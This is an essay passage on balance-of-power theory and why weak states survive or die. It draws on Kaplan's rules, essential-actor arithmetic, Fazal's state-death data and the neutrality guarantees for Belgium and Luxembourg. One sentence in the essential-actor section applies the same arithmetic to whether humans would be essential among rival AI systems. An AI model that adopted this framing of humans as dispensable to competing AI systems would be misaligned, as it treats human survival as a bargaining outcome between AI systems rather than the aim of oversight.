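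Bull could also concede the point. He admitted that the balance must look like a brutal principle to a weak state sacrificed to it, and his claim that the sacrifice preserved order does not depend on the victim's consent. But then his argument gives only the other states a reason to accept the sacrifice. The victim remains free to resist, and resistance also disrupts order. Anyone who credits the partitions with keeping the peace in eastern Europe has to account for the wars of 1830 and 1863, when Poles rose again.

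Another problem is that the great powers decide when order requires a sacrifice, and they are usually the ones who receive the land. A government that stands to gain a province will tend to overestimate how much the continent's peace depends on the transfer. Bull may still be right that order sometimes has to come first, but one way to check such claims is to ask whether the powers would still have thought the sacrifice necessary if none of them could keep any of the territory.

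## Which states can a balance lose without breaking down?

Bull accepted that a balance of power may sacrifice weak states, but he gave no way to tell in advance which ones. Morton Kaplan, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, had tried to identify such states twenty years earlier in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). He called a state an essential actor if its elimination would endanger the balance. His rules for maintaining a balance protect only essential actors from elimination.

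### Kaplan's six rules

Kaplan thought that a balance-of-power system would last only as long as its main members generally followed six rules. In plain words, they are:

1. Try to grow stronger, but negotiate rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than miss a chance to grow stronger.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that is becoming dominant.
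5. Restrain any state that wants to put some higher authority or cause above independent states.
6. Let a defeated essential actor return as a normal partner, or else raise an inessential actor to essential status. Treat every essential actor as a possible ally.

States spare an enemy that is an essential actor because they may soon need it as an ally. In January 1815, nine months after allied armies had entered Paris, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France against Prussia and Russia, their partners in the war against Napoleon. They could hardly have done so if they had broken up France.

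This reasoning does not protect a state too weak to matter as an ally. After the war of 1866, Prussia took no land from Austria, and the two became allies in 1879. But Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt, because their soldiers were more useful in the Prussian army than as allies.

Kaplan wanted at least five essential actors, and preferably more. With only three, if two destroyed the third in a war, they would be left as rivals, and the weaker would have no possible ally if the other pulled ahead. With five, a threatened state has more possible partners, and the system has some room for mistakes. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, added that with so few major states, one government's decision can be decisive, whereas the thousands of separate decisions made inside a country tend to average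 out. Losing an important state may therefore unsettle the whole system. But five was a feature of his model, and he had no proof that a balance requires it.

Under the last rule, a weak state could become a great power. If a great power has collapsed, the others may raise an inessential actor to replace it. That actor would need to be strong enough for its support to change the outcome of a contest, and the existing powers would have to accept it as a partner.

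Italy's rise is one example of how a minor state can become essential. The kingdom of Sardinia sent troops to the Crimean War in 1855 and won a seat at the peace congress in Paris. A French army helped it push Austria out of Lombardy in 1859, and within two years it had absorbed most of the peninsula. As the kingdom of Italy, it forced Austria to fight on two fronts in 1866, and it sat with the great powers at a conference in London the next year. Sardinia needed a great power's help to rise, and several other minor states disappeared in the process. Kaplan's rule gives no particular weak state a claim to promotion, and great powers that already have enough partners have little reason to promote anyone.

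In *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a 1958 review of Kaplan's book, the economist Kenneth Boulding complained that Kaplan had not explained how states come to accept the rules or how an actor becomes essential. He remarked that eighteenth-century Poland "clearly did not make the club". Without an independent test, the term "essential" risks being circular, because Poland would count as inessential only because the balance went on after its neighbours destroyed it.

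Boulding also thought Kaplan had left out the forces that determine how big a state needs to be. When better communications allow governments to run larger territories, larger states tend to absorb smaller ones, much as larger firms do in a market with economies of scale. If he was right, an essential state could become inessential by the next century without declining.

### Would self-interested states follow the rules?

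William Riker, a political scientist who applied game theory to politics, raised a deeper problem with Kaplan's rules in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Under those rules, states should take every chance to grow stronger but also spare a defeated great power, even though taking its territory may be their best chance to grow. Riker saw nothing in a winner's self-interest that would reliably make it stop. He expected rational players to form coalitions just large enough to win, since each extra member would take a share of the spoils, and to take what they could from the losers.

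Suppose A, B and C each have a strength of 10, and A and B have just defeated C. If both spare C, all three stay at 10. If they divide it, they have 15 each. If A holds back while B takes everything, A faces a rival twice as strong. A may well prefer C to survive as a possible ally, but taking half of C is safer than trusting B. A and B can still spare C for Kaplan's reason if they expect to need it later and each would notice in time if the other began to cheat, but either condition can fail after a war.

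Kaplan had already conceded part of this in 1961. He wrote that nobody had derived the balance from a game model, and that there might be no best strategy of that kind. A real balance might then persist because statesmen misjudged their interests, or because their culture ruled out certain moves. He mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who misunderstand their situation can both do better than two who reason correctly. If European rulers spared one another for reasons like these, the safety of even essential states depended on habits that could change.

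### Counting who is essential

In the chapter *System stability and the balance of power* from their book *The Balance of Power* (1989), Niou, Ordeshook and Rose looked for conditions under which states that care only about their own strength and survival would still not eliminate one another. In their model, a coalition is winning if it is stronger than everyone outside it. A state is essential if it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining. This definition answers Boulding's complaint because one can work out which states are essential before anyone attacks.

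If four states have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, a coalition needs more than 50 to win. The states with 30 and 20 have exactly 50 between them and need the smallest state to win, so it is essential. If the strengths are instead 40, 30, 25 and 5, the two middle states already have 55, and no other coalition needs the smallest state to win either.

| Coalition of larger states | 40, 30, 20, 10: without and with the smallest | 40, 30, 25, 5: without and with the smallest |
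|---|---|---|
| Largest alone | 40, then 50 | 40, then 45 |
| Second alone | 30, then 40 | 30, then 35 |
| Third alone | 20, then 30 | 25, then 30 |
| Largest and second | 70, then 80 | 70, then 75 |
| Largest and third | 60, then 70 | 65, then 70 |
| Second and third | **50, then 60** | 55, then 60 |
| All three | 90, then 100 | 95, then 100 |

Only the pair in bold goes from losing to winning.

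A state's size is a poor guide to whether a balance can lose it. In a system of 49, 49 and 2, the state with 2 is essential because either larger state needs it to beat the other. In a system of 26, 26, 26 and 22, the state with 22 is inessential because any two of the others already have 52, while one of them with its help has only 48.

A state can also stop being essential without doing anything. If the largest state in the first example loses 1 unit to the second, the two middle states have 51 and no longer need the smallest. A state can also become essential through changes elsewhere. If the largest state in the system of 40, 30, 25 and 5 takes 3 units from the second and 2 from the third, the two middle states have exactly 50 and need the smallest. Weak states can therefore become more valuable as a would-be hegemon grows. The same arithmetic would determine whether humans were essential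 among rival AI systems.

### What the proof guarantees

Niou and colleagues prove that essential states can secure their survival in this model and that inessential ones cannot. A plan by three states to divide the fourth shows why. In the system of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the smallest state can respond by offering to join the middle two against the largest. They would then have 40 units to share instead of 10, and they need its help to be sure of winning. The largest state will then make offers of its own, and the plan to divide the smallest is no longer safe for anyone who joins it. In the system of 40, 30, 25 and 5, the smallest state can make the same offer, but the middle two can attack the largest without it and would rather not share the gains.

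An essential state can also save itself by giving up some of its strength. In an earlier example, A had 17 units, B and C had 10 each, and D had 4. D is essential by this definition, since B and C together have 20 of the 41 units and adding D would take them past half. If A and B threaten to divide D, it can give A 3.5 units, which brings A to exactly half the total. No coalition can then beat A, and nobody will help A gain more, because with more than half it could conquer them all. The distribution stops changing, and D survives with half a unit.

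An essential state may be sure to survive in this sense and still suffer heavy losses, including territory. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call a system "system stable" when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty, but "resource stable" only if nothing except unequal economic growth can change the distribution of wealth and power.

This kind of balance also doesn't need Kaplan's five members. If three states each have less than half the total power, any two can beat the third, so all three are essential.

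The proof depends on strong assumptions. States want a single resource, which they can divide into any amounts and also use to fight. The total is fixed in the basic model. The stronger coalition always wins and loses nothing in the fighting, everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and any state can ally with any other. The book later adds economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

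Relaxing these assumptions can help or harm a weak state. If seizing a state would use up 6 units and it has only 5, its neighbours have good reason to leave it alone, even though it is inessential. An essential state may still fall if the ally that needs it is a continent away.

The result also depends on why states form a defending coalition. In this model, they help a threatened state because it has something to contribute. Inessential states would also be safe if, as Gentz hoped, some coalition always stood ready to stop an aggressor, whether or not it needed the victim's contribution. But self-interested states have no obvious reason to form a coalition to defend inessential ones.

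Partners have to trust one another to divide the gains as agreed, because under anarchy nobody enforces the agreement. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, therefore built a version of the model without outside enforcement. They found at least one possible world in which a balance of power secures every state's sovereignty, and compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This is a good reply to the claim that self-interested states could never sustain a balance, though Riker could still object that conditions in Europe were different.

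### Testing the rules

Kaplan hoped to test his ideas by having people play a game. Kaplan, Burns and Quandt presented a simplified contest in *Theoretical analysis of the "balance of power"* (1960) because the computers of the time could not work through every strategy and every division of the spoils. They expected human players to discard the least promising strategies at once and eliminate others through repeated play until they reached an equilibrium, if one existed. A year later, they had not yet used the game systematically.

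In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) ran a seven-player simulation many times over the internet and compared the distribution of power in each run with the number of players left at the end. The aim was to test whether results from models like that of Niou and his co-authors hold when people make the decisions in a more complicated setting. Some patterns were clear when Van Belle examined one factor at a time, but analyzing several factors together produced a modest surprise. Such a simulation can reveal mistakes that a model with perfectly rational players leaves out, but it is weaker evidence about restraint because the players do not risk losing a real country.

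In *Alliance Behavior in Balance of Power Systems* (1975), Patrick McGowan and Robert Rood reasoned that if states ally with whoever suits their interests at the moment, as Kaplan thought, new alliances should form at random times. They also expected the rate of new alliances to fall before an upheaval such as a general war. They compared 55 nineteenth-century alliances with a Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, and concluded that the record supported Kaplan. But alliances could also form at random times if they had many unrelated causes, and their timing is no evidence that victorious states spared essential actors.

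Testing that rule directly is harder. Kaplan warned that his terms were so vague that the theory could be made to fit almost any set of facts. For example, Britain rearmed under Stanley Baldwin in the 1930s, but clearly not enough, and the theory gives no way to decide whether that counts as following the rule to grow stronger.

The break-up of Austria-Hungary in 1918 raises the same difficulty. No state of similar strength took the empire's place. Someone who thinks it was essential can point out how easily Germany came to dominate central Europe twenty years later, but other great powers still defeated Germany, which supports the view that the empire was inessential. Even with the sharper definition, the two sides could not settle the argument without first agreeing on how strong each state was and which states would have been willing to fight together.

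## Which states have died, and did great-power rivalry save or doom them?

Morgenthau and Kaplan argued mostly from examples, while the political scientist Tanisha Fazal tried to count state deaths. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), she noted that scholars often assume survival is a state's main goal, yet nobody had systematically studied how often states die or why. She found that buffer states, which their neighbours' rivalry is supposed to protect, were significantly more likely to die than other states.

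### Counting the deaths

Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. A country can die in this sense while its people, its name and even its borders remain. In a later article, *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal treats the occupations that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States annexed no land in either.

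A count of formal state deaths misses many states that survived only on a stronger power's terms. After the Soviet invasion of 1956, for example, Moscow chose Hungary's government, but the country kept its own foreign ministry and its seat at the United Nations.

States can also die peacefully, as Czechoslovakia did when it split in two at the start of 1993. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, counting both peaceful and violent deaths. Between 1816 and 1945, a state vanished every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently.

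There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now. One death every three years is therefore an average risk of about 0.5 per cent a year for each state, which would give it a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century. Those odds may be good compared with those of Waltz's business firms, but few governments would be happy with them.

To find out which states were at risk, Fazal used event history analysis, a family of statistical methods for studying how long things last. Medical researchers use the same methods to study how long patients live. The analyst follows each state through time and looks for differences between the states that die and those still alive at that point. The analysis includes states that never died, because they are evidence about what helps a state survive.

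Fazal allowed for power, alliances and the changes after the Second World War, and reported that buffer states were "significantly more likely" to die. Here "significantly" means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance; it does not indicate its size. She also reported that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, and that the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous.

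The third result conflicts with what realists generally expect, which is that weakness is dangerous. Strong states fight other strong states, while many weak ones are remote or have nothing a conqueror wants. Germany and Japan were among the most powerful states in the world a few years before the Allies occupied them in 1945.

### Why rivals might destroy the state between them

In Fazal's explanation, when a weaker state lies between two rivals, each fears that the other will seize it and gain strength and a better position for the next war. Both might be content to leave this buffer state independent, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even a sincere promise is unreliable, because the government that made it may fall or change its mind, and under anarchy no one will enforce it.

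Suppose C lies between two rivals, A and B. A would lose 10 units if B took C, and a net 1 unit if it took C itself, so A would rather leave C alone. But if A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will move first, waiting has an expected loss of 3 units, and A will take C even though it doesn't want it. To prevent this, B would have to convince A that the chance is below 10 per cent, and rivals seldom trust each other that much.

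The usual balance-of-power argument adds B's response. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will fight over C, and such a war would cost A 20 units, the expected cost of taking C rises from 1 to 5. Waiting is now cheaper and C survives. In general, A takes C when

*q* × *H* > *k* + *r* × *W*

where *q* is the chance that B will otherwise take C, *H* is the harm to A if that happens, *k* is the net cost of taking and holding C, *r* is the chance that B will fight, and *W* is what that war would cost A.

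Both accounts fit into this inequality. Hostility between A and B tends to raise both *q*, which endangers C, and *r*, which protects it, so C's prospects depend on which rises more. C is in most danger when its neighbours deeply distrust each other but one of them is too busy or too badly beaten to fight. In the example, if a war elsewhere cuts the chance that B will fight from 20 to 5 per cent, A's expected loss from taking C falls to 2, and A takes it.

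### Which deaths fit which account

The Baltic states fit Fazal's account closely. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to place Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere, and a few weeks later they added Lithuania. Neither government trusted the other for long. In June 1940, while the German army was conquering France, Soviet troops occupied all three countries. Moscow had reason to fear a German advance along the Baltic coast, and there was little risk just then that Germany would fight to stop the occupation.

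Fazal also cites Poland, Korea and Paraguay as states that suffered because they lay between rivals. Poland's neighbours feared one another, so they partitioned the country to stop any one of them from taking all of it. Japan wanted control of Korea partly because it feared Russia, as Fazal would expect. But Korea lost its independence only after Japan had beaten its rivals, and Morgenthau's account explains that timing better.

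Paraguay could be used as evidence for either answer. It lost a terrible war to Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in 1870, and Brazilian troops stayed in its capital until 1876. Brazil and Argentina each took land, but neither would let the other have the rest. Brazilian diplomats even backed Paraguay against some of Argentina's larger claims because they wanted a buffer between the two countries. This rivalry probably helped Paraguay recover as an independent country, though it didn't prevent the defeat or the occupation.

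Other deaths had little to do with buffers. The unification of Italy and Germany removed more than a dozen states between 1859 and 1871. Hanover, for example, lay between two parts of Prussia, which wanted to connect them. In India, Britain annexed Nagpur in 1854 after its ruler died without an heir the British would accept, and no rival power was close enough to object.

Nagpur illustrates a weakness in using Fazal's result against the balance of power. She compares buffers with all other states, but someone who believes that rivals keep each other out would compare a buffer with a similar state that has one strong neighbour and nobody to restrain it.

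The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose 90 states are far from any strong power and each has a 0.1 per cent risk of death a year, while ten states are next to a single unopposed power and each has a 2 per cent risk. Their average risk is 0.29 per cent. If buffers have a 1 per cent risk, they die more than three times as often as these other states, even though having a second strong neighbour has halved the danger from the first. Controlling for a state's own power and alliances does not remove this problem. Fazal's evidence shows that being between rivals is dangerous for a state, but it is weaker evidence that buffers would have been better off if one of the rivals had disappeared.

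Some buffer states survived, often helped by skilful diplomacy. By Fazal's count, about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned. Nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones returned. Outside help also mattered in many cases, such as Kuwait's in 1991, so a conquered people may have to wait until another power has its own reason to defeat the conqueror.

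### Rival explanations

Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, examined territorial disputes as another possible route to state death. This is a natural challenge to Fazal, because territorial disputes could cause both the rivalries that make a country a buffer and the wars that destroy it. Being a buffer might then not endanger a state in itself.

Douglas Lemke took up this objection in a book that defines states much more broadly than Fazal does. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reports strong evidence that buffers are especially likely to die, and none that territorial disagreements explain both buffer status and death. Buffers were also more likely to lose wars, which accounts for part of the danger. Because Lemke used different cases and devised new measures for them, his result is a better check on Fazal's than rerunning her data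 would have been.

Karen Ruth Adams argues in *Attack and conquer* (2003) that the danger states face depends on whether military technology favours offence, defence or deterrence. Offence is the ability to take territory, and defence is the ability to hold it. Deterrence is the ability to punish an attacker severely even if the attack can't be stopped, which nuclear weapons allow a state to do. She predicts that states will attack and conquer one another most often when offence has the advantage.

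Adams's argument adds to Fazal's theory more than it replaces it. In the inequality above, weapons that favour the defender raise *k*, and nuclear weapons raise *W* enormously. Adams can therefore help explain why conquest was common in some periods and rare in others, and Fazal's mechanism helps explain which states were conquered. Adams's own statistical work suggests a limit, because offence–defence theory performed reasonably well for conflicts between great powers but not for those involving lesser states, and most of the states that have died were lesser ones. Nuclear deterrence alone also cannot explain why conquest became so rare in postwar Africa, where most states had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them on their behalf.

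### Whose deaths count?

All these results depend on which political communities count as states. Wimmer and Min complain in *From Empire to Nation-State* that quantitative research on war treats the independent nation-state as the obvious unit and largely leaves out other kinds. Much of that research uses a list of states from the Correlates of War project. For the years before 1920, the list includes only states that had at least 500,000 people and resident diplomats from both Britain and France. Britain and France, the two largest colonial powers, therefore helped determine which conquests the statistics include through their choices of where to post diplomats.

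Fazal revised this list in an appendix to her book, and she treats recognition as part of what needs explaining. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, she writes, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with imperial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Rulers in Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab took their treaties with Britain as recognition of their statehood, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there. It is hard to tell how much protection an embassy gave, because a government that planned to annex a country had little reason to open one.

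Leaving out colonised peoples could distort the answer about rivalry in either direction. Some of their states died by Fazal's mechanism, because Europeans were racing each other. In 1894 the British agent Frederick Lugard beat a French expedition to Nikki, in the West African kingdom of Borgu, and four years later Britain and France partitioned the kingdom. Other states, like Nagpur, faced one empire with no competitor in reach.

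Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) is the fullest attempt to include such cases. He counts a state wherever state-like institutions control a populated territory, with or without diplomatic recognition. He calls the unrecognised ones "territorial contenders". Somaliland, which has governed itself since 1991, is an example. In this much larger set of states, he too finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death, and that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival.

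The wider definition has drawbacks. Lemke counts Somalia as having died in 1991, although no other state took over its foreign policy. He also counts cases where a territorial contender replaces a government. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the book, asks whether regime change by people who held no territory should then count as a death too. There is also no strong reason to think that the same causes explain why neighbours absorb a buffer state and why a government falls to rebels.

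Gleditsch also points to Lemke's finding that the norm of sovereignty after 1945 seems to have lowered the death rate of territorial contenders more than that of recognised states, even though the norm formally protects only recognised states. The end of colonial conquest may be part of the reason. Gleditsch thinks Lemke's findings as a whole fit the English School's idea of a society with rules better than they fit realism.

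### Conquest after 1945, and Ukraine

Since 1945 states have seldom tried to annex an entire recognised neighbour. Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 lasted about seven months. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and installed a government, but it claimed no Cambodian territory beyond some disputed islands. Fazal mainly credits a norm against territorial conquest, which the United States backed and the United Nations Charter codified. She accepts that nuclear weapons and trade helped, and that many states obey the norm out of self-interest or fear of punishment. She also thinks the norm has harmed some of the people it was meant to help. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on plundering his country partly because he did not need a strong army to guard its borders.

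Dan Altman is more sceptical about the norm. In *Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945* (2020) he argues that would-be conquerors used to start a war and then occupy large areas, but now more often seize a small place, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hope to avoid a war. Since such seizures have not declined, Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than respecting borders. If he is right, a weak state is protected only to the extent that taking it looks likely to start a fight.

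Russia's attack on Ukraine is the hardest test of these ideas so far. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an E-International Relations interview published three months after Russia annexed Crimea, Fazal said Ukraine could in some ways be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO. She guessed that the West would have reacted much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. Russia did try in February 2022, and Western governments responded with far heavier sanctions than in 2014 and large deliveries of weapons.

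Her mechanism fits Ukraine only loosely. Russia could lose the country as a buffer only if Ukrainians chose to join the other side, since NATO was not going to conquer it. Vladimir Putin had also been saying since 2008 that Ukraine was not a real state, which sounds more like imperial ambition than fear of a rival. The balance of power did not keep Russia out either. Western leaders would not risk a nuclear war by sending troops, so in the terms used earlier *r* was low. Instead, they helped raise *k* by arming people who were already fighting hard. The government in Kyiv survived the first assault and kept conducting its own foreign policy, so Ukraine did not die by Fazal's definition, though it lost much territory and very many lives.

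By March 2025, Fazal thought the norm against conquest was crumbling (*Conquests Are Back*, 2025). Many countries had kept up normal relations with Moscow, and the American government was wavering. She worried most about small seizures, because they provoke less resistance and so make the next one easier, and about any settlement that gave international recognition to Russia's gains. She also noted that President Trump had refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the norm highly resilient, since most states still accept the borders that followed the Second World War. Both judgements can be true, because a norm that nearly every government accepts can still fail to protect the neighbours of the few that reject it.

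If the norm disappears, Fazal expects buffer states to be in particular danger again. She names Nepal and Bhutan, between China and India, and Kuwait, between Iran and Saudi Arabia, as well as former Soviet republics and satellites. Mongolia would be at risk if Russia and China fell out, because neither could be sure that the other would not seize it first. When Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in 1969, Mongolia remained independent, but as a Soviet ally with Soviet soldiers on its soil.

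## How well did guaranteed neutrality protect Belgium, Switzerland and Luxembourg?

A buffer state is in danger partly because neither neighbour can trust the other to leave it alone. In the nineteenth century the great powers tried to solve this problem with treaties of guaranteed neutrality, in which they promised to respect or defend a small state's neutral status and the small state promised to keep out of their wars. These treaties are the clearest case of great powers deliberately using a balance to protect the weak. Switzerland has not been invaded in more than two centuries under such a regime, but Germany invaded both Belgium and Luxembourg twice in 26 years.

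Ordinary neutrality is a choice a state makes when others go to war. Littell (1920) explains in *The Neutralization of States* that a permanently neutral state has that status in peacetime too, and that other powers may impose it. Such a state can fight only in self-defence and can't promise to defend anyone else. It therefore can't offer a coalition its own strength, which is the main thing a weak state has to offer, and it depends on the guarantors still wanting it to be neutral.

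### What the powers feared

France invaded Switzerland in 1798, and the country was soon a battlefield. At the end of 1813 the armies allied against Napoleon crossed it in the other direction to attack France. Each side had reason to fear that the other would march through again, and at Vienna on 20 March 1815 the powers offered to recognise Switzerland's perpetual neutrality.

The powers broke their promise to respect Swiss neutrality almost at once. After Napoleon returned from exile, the Allies pressed the Swiss in May to join them and let Allied troops cross Switzerland. The Swiss agreed. On 20 November, after Waterloo, the powers recognised Swiss neutrality again, guaranteed Swiss territory and declared that the crossing set no precedent. They also stated that Swiss neutrality "accords with the true interests of European policy", in the translation on Project Runeberg. *Did the Final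 Act of the Congress of Vienna Define Switzerland's International Borders?* (Cavaleri, 2023) describes the result as a stable buffer against any new French expansion.

The Swiss historian Paul Schweizer argued that the November act acknowledged Switzerland's neutrality but guaranteed only its territory. Littell thinks this was a weak argument, meant to free Switzerland from outside supervision. The distinction hardly matters for protection against invasion, since an army can't march into a country without violating its territory.

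In 1815 the powers had also joined Belgium to the Dutch kingdom as a barrier against France, and set aside 60 million francs of France's war indemnity for fortresses there. The Belgians revolted in 1830. Many of them would have welcomed union with France, but Britain feared that this would give France the coast opposite England. A son of the French king was a candidate for the new Belgian throne until British pressure made his father refuse it. France was glad to be rid of the barrier, and a neutral neighbour suited it much better than another hostile one.

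The five great powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia) agreed in London in January 1831 that Belgium should be perpetually neutral, and put this into a treaty that November. The Dutch king refused to agree until 1838, so the final treaties date from 19 April 1839. Article 7 made Belgium "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State", and the five powers guaranteed that neutrality. Belgium kept its army but had to give up parts of Luxembourg and Limburg that it had governed for eight years.

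By then the guarantors had already had to act. A Dutch army invaded in August 1831, the new king of the Belgians appealed for help, and French troops drove the invaders out. The French returned in 1832 to expel the Dutch garrison from Antwerp, while Britain and France embargoed Dutch ships. Austria, Prussia and Russia declined to use force. Britain worried that the French would stay in Belgium, but they left.

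Luxembourg belonged to the Dutch king but had a Prussian garrison in its fortress, one of the strongest in Europe. After the German Confederation broke up in 1866, Napoleon III tried to buy the country. Prussia objected, and France then demanded that the garrison leave. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, chaired a conference in London to settle the dispute. In June 1867 he told the Commons that France and Prussia would have been at war if the conference had failed, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

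The treaty of 11 May 1867 made Luxembourg perpetually neutral under a "collective guarantee". Prussia withdrew its troops, and the Dutch king promised to demolish the fortress and keep only enough soldiers for public order. Luxembourg had little say in this. According to the minutes in *Traité de Londres du 11 mai 1867 relatif au grand-duché de Luxembourg*, printed by the lower house of the Belgian parliament, Luxembourg's delegates arrived the night before the conference opened without having seen the draft treaty. When they asked the powers to pay for the demolition, Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, called the idea inadmissible. Belgium's delegate obtained a signed declaration that other neutral states could keep their fortresses.

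A simple example shows why two rivals, A and B, may prefer to leave a small state, C, neutral rather than fight for it. Suppose A values holding C at 10, a neutral C at 0, and B holding C at −10. B's values are the mirror image, and a war over C lowers each side's payoff by 4, whoever wins. If each is equally likely to win, both can expect −4 from war, so both prefer a neutral C. A will prefer war only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 70 per cent, or above 90 per cent if guarantors would double the loss from fighting. But this assumes that A wants C for itself. If A only wants to march through C to attack B, the march may decide who wins a much larger war.

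### Joint and separate guarantees

When guarantors are bound separately (lawyers say "severally"), each must act even if the others do nothing. A joint or collective guarantee may require them only to act together.

Whether guarantors can act alone or must act together can make a very large difference. Suppose one of five guarantors invades, and each of the other four has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to fight. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one helps is about 94 per cent. If all four must agree, the chance of help is about 6 per cent. If the invader must also consent, help never comes. The first two figures assume that governments decide independently. In practice, each is more willing to fight if it expects others to join, but this doesn't change the last result.

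Stanley disliked guarantees and hesitated for days before accepting the Luxembourg guarantee. His father, the Earl of Derby, was prime minister, and Hansard reports him telling the Lords on 4 July 1867 that Britain was itself bound in honour to respect Luxembourg's neutrality. If another signatory violated it, Britain would have the right to go to war but no duty to do so alone. Stanley had put it more gently, saying that the powers could be called on to act together but that Britain was "not bound single-handed to make up the deficiencies of the rest", as The Spectator quoted him.

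Lord Houghton saw that the states likely to invade Luxembourg had all signed the treaty, so if a breach by one of them released the others, the guarantee would fail in the case it was meant for. In June a critic in the Commons had joked that the guarantee as first proposed would have obliged the signatories to defend Luxembourg only against an outsider such as the Emperor of China. But he feared that the treaty as signed might oblige Britain to go to war. Earl Russell reported that people in Prussia were saying it was no use signing a treaty with England.

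Derby had a good argument from precedent. In March 1856 seven powers guaranteed the Ottoman Empire "in common", and about two weeks later Britain, France and Austria signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally". The second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each of the three separately.

The conference minutes partly support both sides. Prussia's delegate, who proposed the clause, said he wanted Luxembourg to have the same guarantee as Belgium, which Derby himself thought bound each power separately. But two days later Belgium's delegate observed that his country's neutrality was different in that *each* of the powers guaranteed it, and the minutes record no objection. Derby probably had the stronger argument about the wording. Littell still calls Derby's doctrine a fallacy, because it leaves the treaty with hardly any purpose and because a collective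 guarantee is normally meant to be stronger than a simple one.

The 1839 treaties placed the Belgian settlement under the guarantee of the five courts, without using the word "severally" about Belgium. In 1832, Austria, Prussia and Russia had not treated the promise as a duty to fight. The protection a separate guarantee gave still depended on what each guarantor wanted to do.

### Belgium in 1870

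France and Prussia went to war in July 1870. Within days Bismarck published a draft treaty from earlier talks, under which Prussia would have helped France acquire Belgium. Both countries had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, but the British government suspected that the winner might take Belgium.

William Gladstone, now prime minister, had his government sign two new treaties rather than rely on the treaty of 1839. He told the Commons that he could not accept that a guarantee binds every party regardless of its position at the time, in a speech reprinted by the regimental history site The Lonsdale Battalion. In the first treaty, dated 9 August and printed in The London Gazette, Britain promised to use its army and navy alongside Prussia's to defend Belgium if France invaded. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, signed two days later, promised France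 the same help if Prussia invaded. Britain would not fight beyond Belgium's borders. Both treaties would lapse twelve months after France and Prussia made peace, leaving the guarantee of 1839 in force.

These treaties made the threat much more precise. Whichever side entered Belgium first would bring a British army and the world's strongest fleet into the war on its enemy's side. Neither side lost anything by accepting, because its opponent faced the same restriction.

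Neither army invaded Belgium. The *Gazette* printed the treaties on 2 September, the day a French army surrendered at Sedan, a few miles from the Belgian frontier. Thousands of French soldiers escaped over the border, where the Belgians disarmed and interned them.

British policy deserves some of the credit, but the temptation to invade Belgium was also modest, because the Germans could enter France directly through Alsace and Lorraine and within weeks were winning there. Luxembourg got no new treaties. Bismarck accused it of helping the French and announced in December that Prussia no longer felt bound by its neutrality. He took no further action, and the war ended soon afterwards.

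### The invasions of 1914 and 1940

By 1914 France had fortified its border with Germany, so the German army planned to go round the fortresses through Belgium, beat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Seizing Belgium was not the purpose of the plan, so Germany offered to respect Belgian independence and pay for any damage if Belgium let German troops through.

German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August. That evening Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to answer its demand. Belgium refused, and the invasion began on 4 August. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, admitted to the Reichstag that this broke international law and promised to right the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims.

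Britain went to war over Belgium but did nothing for Luxembourg. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had asked for advice on the 1867 treaty and concluded that the violation "entailed no obligation upon us to take action", as The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* quotes him. Britain was still reading the treaty as Derby had 47 years earlier.

Belgium has a coast facing England and Luxembourg is landlocked, so British interests, like the treaties, gave Britain more reason to defend Belgium. We therefore can't conclude from these two cases that separate guarantees work and joint ones don't. The Cabinet decided on 29 July that helping Belgium would be more a matter of policy than of legal obligation. Littell notes that when Grey asked the Commons for support, he relied first on the danger to Britain if Germany controlled the Channel and North Sea coasts. The treaty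 still mattered, because several ministers who would not have fought for France alone were willing to fight over Belgium.

The Lonsdale Battalion recounts that David Lloyd George, who was in that Cabinet, later argued that a clear British warning in July might have made Germany pause. Perhaps it would have swayed the civilian leaders, but the generals had already allowed for a small British force in Belgium and thought it would arrive too late or be too weak to stop them. In the terms used earlier for buffer states, Germany could expect a high *r* (the chance that someone would fight over Belgium) and still invade, because it underrated *W* (the cost of that fight) and thought the whole war depended on speed.

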